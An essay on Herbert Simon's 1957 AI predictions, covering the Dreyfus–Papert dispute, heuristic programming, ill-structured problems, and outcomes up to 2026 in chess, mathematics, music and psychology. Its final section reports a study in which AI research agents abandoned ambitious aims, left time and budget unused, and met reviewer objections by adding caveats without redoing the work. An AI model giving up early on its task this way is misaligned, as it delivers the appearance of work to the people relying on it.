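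He accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the brain by solving the equations that describe its physics, but nobody knew those equations, and solving them would take far too long. In the meantime, he recommended that people and computers work together. A chess player who chose where to look and let a machine count out the alternatives would be "a formidable opponent".

### Whether Simon misled people

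Papert replied to Dreyfus in a draft memo from MIT's Project MAC, dated January 1968. The memo is furious and often funny, and one chapter is called "Liars?". Dreyfus had written that Newell, Shaw and Simon "kept silent" while their chess program was losing. Simon wrote about chess again in an October 1962 article with Peter Simon, and Dreyfus said he gave the impression there that "the chess prediction is almost realized".

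Dreyfus's charge fails, partly because he misread the article, which he thought announced a program that played end games. According to Papert, it described a set of rules that helped people find mating combinations in the middle game, and Simon called the rules a "program" only by analogy. Dreyfus complained that Simon mentioned but did not emphasise that the rules depended on continuing checks, which leave the opponent few replies. Papert found the point stated clearly in four places. Simon conjectured that similar rules would work more widely, but he gave his reasons, and anyone who knew what a chess program involved could see that one good component did not make a champion program.

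The charge of silence mostly fails too. In February 1963, four months after Simon's article, a RAND memorandum described the play of the three early chess programs, including the team's own, as "mediocre". Dreyfus quotes it four pages after making the accusation. But this clears Newell more than Simon, because Dreyfus's bibliography lists Newell as the memorandum's only author, although Dreyfus and Papert both treat it as the whole team's work. It also appeared more than two years after the defeat by the ten-year-old. Simon did co-write the 1958 paper that admitted the program still had bugs. One objection to him remains, which Papert's defence does not address. In the same year, the team cited its experience with chess to forecast that "only moderate extrapolation" was needed, though Simon knew how little the chess program had shown.

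Dreyfus had a stronger case against the field's admirers, though he spoiled it by quoting carelessly. He quoted Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, as saying that chess machines could answer a master's moves with textbook replies into the middle game. Dreyfus left out the next sentence, in which Wiener said the machines would "commit absurdities" when they went wrong. He also mocked W. Ross Ashby, another cyberneticist, for praising a computer's proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal.

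That proof compares a triangle ABC, in which AB equals AC, with itself turned over, as ACB. The two sides match and so does the angle between them, so the triangles are congruent and angle B equals angle C. Ashby wrote that the greatest mathematicians of two thousand years had missed it, but Dreyfus found it attributed to Pappus, around AD 300. Papert added that no computer had discovered it. Marvin Minsky had worked through some rules by hand in 1956, and people retelling the story turned those rules into a program and then into a computer that invented proofs. Papert told this to embarrass Dreyfus, who had not noticed that Gelernter never mentioned the theorem. The story also shows that people exaggerated claims about these machines as they repeated them, as Dreyfus had said.

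### Dreyfus's defeat at chess

Papert denied that the field was stagnating. He said Dreyfus relied on an anthology of the earliest work and judged every project by how intelligent its product looked. Papert compared the field to aviation, where the first aviators built and flew whole aeroplanes but later engineers worked on narrower problems, which an outsider could mistake for a loss of momentum. He also thought the early chess programs had played so few games that they were almost certainly full of bugs. If so, their failures were poor evidence of a limit, and the programs were an equally poor basis for a forecast in 1957.

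Papert's favourite evidence was a chess game he arranged between Dreyfus and a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, while one of Dreyfus's later papers was in press. Dreyfus lost badly. *SIGART*, a newsletter for AI researchers, printed the game with a phrase from his RAND paper, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. The original sentence supports him, since it is plainly about the programs of 1965.

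Greenblatt's chess program was a greater problem for Dreyfus's larger thesis. Dreyfus had claimed that significant progress in some activities, including chess, would need an entirely different kind of computer, and had suggested that digital computers were near their limit. Papert asked whether Greenblatt's program was significant progress. Either answer damages the claim about chess. If it was, Dreyfus's way of locating the limit had misled him within two years, and if it was not, the limit might lie beyond the ability of most human players. Dreyfus's complaint about slow progress in translation survived, because Papert accepted that ambiguity was a serious problem and had no successful translation program to cite in reply.

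### What was left of the argument about human abilities

Papert's main criticism was that Dreyfus treated his own failure to imagine a program as proof that none could exist. Dreyfus had argued, for example, that a computer could not interpret words in context, because each word depends on the others and the computer would have to interpret all of them before it could interpret any. Papert answered with two equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, whose unknowns also depend on each other. Anyone who has done school algebra can solve them (x is 100 and y is 1), so mutual dependence may make a problem hard without making it impossible.

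He also caught Dreyfus in a mistake about checkers. Dreyfus had said that checkers programs succeeded because they could explore every possibility as many as twenty moves deep. With only five legal moves at each turn, there are about 95 trillion sequences of that length, and a computer that examined a million a second would need three years to choose one move. Samuel's program could not have done this, so Dreyfus had not found the sharp difference between checkers and chess that his theory needed. In the horse race example, Dreyfus was holding the machine to a standard that people don't meet, since a person may also fail to hear about the allergy.

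These replies defeat the claim to have found a limit on all digital computers. Later evidence also counts against it, since language models running on digital computers now handle sentences like Bar-Hillel's easily. These models do not work by searching a list of facts, a method Dreyfus was right to doubt.

His point about goals held up better. A manager who drafts a sick-leave policy may discover what she wants only when she sees a draft she dislikes. Papert cited programs that solved algebra problems written in English, completed geometric analogies and picked out the separate objects in a drawing. Simon's argument about management needed a program that could discover its goals as the manager does, but in each of Papert's examples the programmer had already decided what would count as success.

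Papert thought progress was slow because intelligence came from a large stock of knowledge and from operations on it, so an intelligent machine would have to be a large system. He stressed money and a shortage of talented people as the obstacles. He wrote that even a robot that could use a carpenter's simple tools might need more knowledge than one programmer could give it with one IBM 7094, a large computer of the early 1960s. If Papert was right, neither Dreyfus's despair of digital computers nor Simon's high expectations of them within ten years was justified.

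## Ill-structured problems and the four predictions, 1960 to 2026

Management researchers took up heuristic programming soon after the Pittsburgh talk. By 1961 there was enough of this work for Fred Tonge to survey in *The Use of Heuristic Programming in Management Science*. Much like Simon, Tonge argued that solving problems intelligently means being selective as well as fast, and that people do this with heuristics.

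### Heuristics in the factory

Tonge had written a program for planning assembly lines. Suppose a product has to leave the line every ten minutes and making it involves six tasks of 6, 5, 4, 5, 7 and 3 minutes. If workers can do the tasks in any order, three stations are enough, because the tasks pair off as 6 + 4, 5 + 5 and 7 + 3. If they have to follow the order listed, they need four. A real product may have dozens of tasks, some of which must come before others, and far too many possible arrangements to check.

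*Summary of a Heuristic Line Balancing Procedure* describes the program's three phases. The program first grouped neighbouring tasks into larger ones, which simplified the problem. It then assigned the groups to stations, splitting a group only when it could not find a solution otherwise. Finally, it moved tasks between stations to even out the work. In *A Heuristic Program for Assembly Line Balancing*, Tonge (1960) aimed for an acceptable arrangement, not necessarily the best one, and concluded that the approach was useful for complex problems in industrial management.

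Rod Burstall's 1966 program for designing electricity distribution networks shows more clearly what heuristics could add. Integer linear programming could find the best network, but the computation grew so quickly that the method was impractical beyond nine or ten stations. Burstall's program handled networks of 16 stations. Its designs compared well with those of experienced engineers, though they were not always the best possible.

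Heuristics became ordinary tools in operations research. *Heuristic methods and applications* (1989) found 442 articles about them in 37 journals over sixteen years. Simon had been right that operations researchers could use them. But the problems Tonge and Burstall tackled were numerical and had definite goals, so they were ill-structured by the 1957 definition only because nobody had a practical algorithm. They were also problems for factory managers and engineers, whom Simon thought operations research already served fairly well, rather than for vice-presidents, who still lacked such help.

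### Newell's weak methods

In 1969 Newell wrote a chapter on ill-structured problems for the volume *Progress in Operations Research*. According to Simon's *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Newell characterised them as the problems for which people have only weak methods. A weak method works on many kinds of problem but needs a lot of search, because it uses little knowledge of any one kind.

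The simplest weak method is generate and test, in which you produce possible solutions until one passes. You can open a safe this way, but if the combination is three numbers from 0 to 99, it may take a million attempts. In hill climbing, another weak method, you make a small change, keep it if it improves the solution, and repeat. This may leave you with a solution that every small change makes worse, even though a much better one exists elsewhere.

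Newell hoped to show that every problem-solving method in artificial intelligence was an improvement on generate and test. Bennett and Dietterich explain in *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods* that he wanted to understand how a method's generality relates to its power. To solve x + 4 = 11, you could try one whole number after another, and the same procedure would work on a much more complicated equation if you changed the test. Or you could subtract 4 from 11 and get the answer at once, but that works only for equations of this form. The second method builds knowledge from the test into the step that produces answers, so it spends no time on wrong ones. Bennett and Dietterich derived several weak methods by repeatedly moving knowledge from the test in this way, though some also needed other changes.

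Newell's account fits scheduling and theorem proving well. It is less useful for an executive drafting a sick-leave policy, because even the generate-and-test method requires a way to test candidate solutions, which the executive lacks.

### Simon's architect

Simon went further in his 1973 paper than Newell had in his chapter. He argued that no real boundary separates well-structured from ill-structured problems, and that artificial intelligence needed no new kind of process to solve the ill-structured ones.

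Simon listed six things that people expect of a well-structured problem. A machine can apply a definite test to any proposed solution. The solver can represent every state of the problem, every move, and anything it may learn while working on it. If the problem involves the outside world, the solver can predict exactly what its actions will do there. All of this takes a feasible amount of computation.

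Simon thought that even logic and chess failed to meet these conditions. Someone proving a theorem may get the idea from a truth table or a similar proof, neither of which was part of the problem as first stated. In chess, the best move is definite in principle, but a real player must rely on a rough evaluation, and the opponent's reply may upset the plan. Choosing one move may therefore be a well-structured problem even though playing the whole game is not. Simon concluded that most problems in the world are ill-structured when we meet them and become well-structured only as someone prepares them for a solver.

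Simon's main example was an architect designing a house. The client supplies little more than a number of rooms and a budget. At first there is no definite test for a good design, and nobody could list in advance everything the architect might consider, from marble to camel hides. But the task reminds the architect of things to settle, such as the floor plan and the structure. The structure brings to mind the utilities, which bring to mind the heating. The heating problem can be stated in numbers. The rooms must stay at 70 degrees when it is 5 below zero outside, and the walls lose heat at a known rate. The architect can solve that and go on to the next part.

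Simon thought a program could do the same by combining a problem solver like GPS with a large memory. The solver would work on the small problem at hand. Whenever it recognized something familiar, the memory would supply new requirements and options that changed the problem. He admitted that the parts of a solution might not fit together. A later decision can undo an earlier one, and an architect who starts with the façade will end up with a different house from one who starts with the rooms.

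To show that real design works like this, Simon quoted an account of how the British navy designed a battleship. Each group of experts had a fairly well-structured job, such as placing the guns or the engines. Near the end their requirements clashed, and officials met to agree on the compromises that would do the ship least harm. Choosing these compromises is the hardest part to program, and Simon's scheme doesn't explain how to do it. A larger memory can supply more requirements, but someone still has to decide which ones to relax.

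Simon also acknowledged that researchers had little experience of building such memories and might meet unforeseen difficulties. Four decades later, Reed (2016), in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, compared puzzles with design problems and supported Simon's claim that the same principles apply to both, though they apply differently as problems become less structured. This is good support for Simon's description of how people solve problems, but it does not show that GPS with a larger memory could have designed a house.

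### The objection from chess

Gigerenzer and Goldstein think Simon was wrong to call chess ill-structured, since its rules cover everything that can happen in the game. Chess is far too large to search completely, but they point out that you can prove a game intractable only if it is well defined.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein use "structure" to describe the game, while Simon used it to describe the task facing a player with limited time and memory. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's usage is more helpful here because it separates problems that are merely large from problems in which people don't know what may happen or what they want. A faster computer helps with the first kind but may not help at all with the second.

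They conclude that heuristics like those people use do best under uncertainty, where the rules are unclear or may change, and that machine learning has the advantage in stable worlds like chess. For example, Google Flu Trends used 50 million search terms to forecast visits to the doctor for flu, but a rule that relied on a single recent data point was substantially more accurate. In another of their examples, a method that counts reasons for and against the candidates in American presidential elections picked Donald Trump in 2016, when big-data forecasts and election markets favoured Hillary Clinton.

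These examples show that a simple rule can beat a complicated one when the past is a poor guide to the future. The election evidence is weak, though, because there are so few elections, and the same method wrongly predicted that Kamala Harris would win in 2024. Both problems are uncertain but have clear goals, and predictions can be checked against the count of visits or votes. They therefore aren't evidence of how well a heuristic would work for judging a school system.

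### Chess and mathematics

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Simon had expected programs to succeed by using the heuristics of expert players. Deep Blue examined some 200 million positions a second, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that Joe Hoane, one of its programmers, said it played "through sheer speed of calculation". Speed did make the difference, but Hoane was slightly too modest, because Deep Blue also scored positions by heuristic rules that its makers had worked out with strong players.

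In 2017, Google's AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned by playing millions of games against itself. It beat the leading conventional program while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second. This supported Simon's view of selective search, but AlphaZero learned which positions to examine without being programmed with experts' methods.

The prediction about mathematics was that a computer would "discover and prove" an important new theorem. This could mean that the computer had to come up with the theorem or only find the proof. Simon had praised the Logic Theorist for discovering proofs of theorems taken from a book, which suggests that finding the proof would be enough. If so, one candidate is the 1996 proof of the Robbins conjecture by William McCune's program. The conjecture, a question in algebra, had been open since the 1930s, but few people outside the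 subject would call it important.

A standard formula estimates how many prime numbers there are up to a given large number. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, puts a tight limit on how far the true count can stray from that estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof would fill more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026).

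Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The same day, Andrew Sutherland of MIT reported that all 175,187 parts of the proof had passed Lean's own checker and that two independently written checkers had accepted the whole proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the tests. A day later the Lean community certified the result. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains that experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis and that two separate tools confirmed that the proof established this statement. This comparison matters because even a flawless proof of a slightly different statement would not prove the hypothesis.

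The theorem is certainly important, and the proof is new. But a person had a large share in finding it. Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Two other results of 2026 help with the parts of the prediction that this one leaves open:

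- In September, OpenAI's internal model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, sometimes give a fluid infinite speed. Scientific American reports a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using, which OpenAI denied.
- In August, Anthropic reported a smaller theorem about the Riemann zeta function, the function behind the hypothesis. Someone had asked Claude to prove the hypothesis itself. Claude failed, but came up with the new theorem along the way. This fits the word "discover" best, because nobody had given Claude the statement.

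With these results, the prediction came true in 2026 on any reasonable reading, 59 years late.

### Music and psychology

Simon predicted that critics would accept a computer's music as having "considerable aesthetic value", but he did not say how many critics or how much value would count as considerable. One favourable judge had already liked the ILLIAC's music in 1957, so on a generous reading the prediction had nearly come true before Simon made it. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's composing program for genuine Bach. This shows that the program could imitate Bach well, but imitation is only part of what a critic looks for.

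Recent evidence is mostly about listeners rather than critics. In November 2025 a song by Breaking Rust, an AI-generated act, topped Billboard's chart of country downloads. The same month, the streaming service Deezer published a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 97 per cent of whom failed to pick out the AI-generated tracks in a listening test. Computers can write music that people buy and cannot tell from human work. This doesn't show whether critics think the music has considerable value, and they have no agreed way of deciding.

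The psychology prediction was wrong in 1967 on any strict reading. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies should have been among the first to simulate thought on a computer, but it was still not doing so in 1969. In 1965–66 its computer ran for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of which were spent on debugging and maintenance. Gigerenzer and Goldstein think psychologists accepted the idea of the mind as a computer only after personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s. Simon agreed with them about the delay.

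Since then, psychologists have routinely described memory and attention as information processing. This may satisfy the second half of the prediction, which allowed theories to take the form of statements in words about programs. But it is hard to say when an ordinary theory of memory becomes a statement about programs, and nobody has counted all psychological theories, so it is unclear how many would make up "most" of them.

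Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is a psychological model in the form of a program. They trained a language model on more than ten million choices that people had made in 160 psychology experiments. It then predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised theories did in nearly every experiment. But nobody can tell from Centaur how a person solves a puzzle, and critics replied that predicting a choice does not explain it. Newell, Shaw and Simon would have had some sympathy with the critics, since in 1958 they wanted a theory to explain the processes behind behaviour as well as predict it.

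### Simon's verdict on his predictions

In September 1998 William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Buffalo, emailed Simon to ask where he had published the chess prediction. Simon gave the reference and added that he regarded all four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He said he would make them again in the same position, for the same reasons, and wrote in brackets, "Some people never seem to learn". The exchange is recorded in Rapaport and Simon (1998).

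The joke suggests that he knew how this would sound. Only the chess prediction had clearly come true by then, and it had taken forty years instead of ten. He may have meant that he had picked the right feats, and the mathematics of 2026 makes that defence stronger than it was when he wrote. But every prediction included "within ten years", and a manager who had relied on that in 1957 would have retired before Deep Blue won. His claim that he would give the same reasons is even harder to accept, because those reasons, the early heuristic programs and the speed of research on them, had led him to the wrong date and largely to the wrong method.

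### Open-ended research in 2026

A computer can check whether it has won a chess game or completed a formal proof, but it can't check its success in much of management. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI on work without such a check. They took the main questions of two unpublished AI research papers and gave each to an agent, a program in which a language model plans and carries out a long task. Each agent had to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments, and access to the web. The people who had written the original papers then reviewed the results.

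The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed research directions much like those of the original authors, then abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They finished with time left and more than half of the model budget unspent, although their papers did not meet the agents' own standard.

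This is early evidence from only two papers, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) add in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the team was already known for its position in the debate about how fast AI will advance. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software went wrong in nearly all the same ways, and the team plans to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

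The connection with Simon's talk is an inference, since the experiment did not set out to test it. A research question of this kind resembles his ill-structured problems because nobody can say exactly in advance what a good answer would be, and researchers often have to change the question as they go. If the comparison is fair, Simon was partly right in 1973 about what was missing. Language models have something like the very large memory he asked for, and it supplies relevant ideas when a task calls for them. But they acquired it by learning from huge amounts of data, whereas the Logic Theorist ran on heuristics that programmers wrote by hand, so his claim that the field needed no new kind of process looks wrong.

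The agents carried on even though they had been warned of many of the problems. They had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. In response, the agents added caveats to their findings, where a researcher might have started again with better data.
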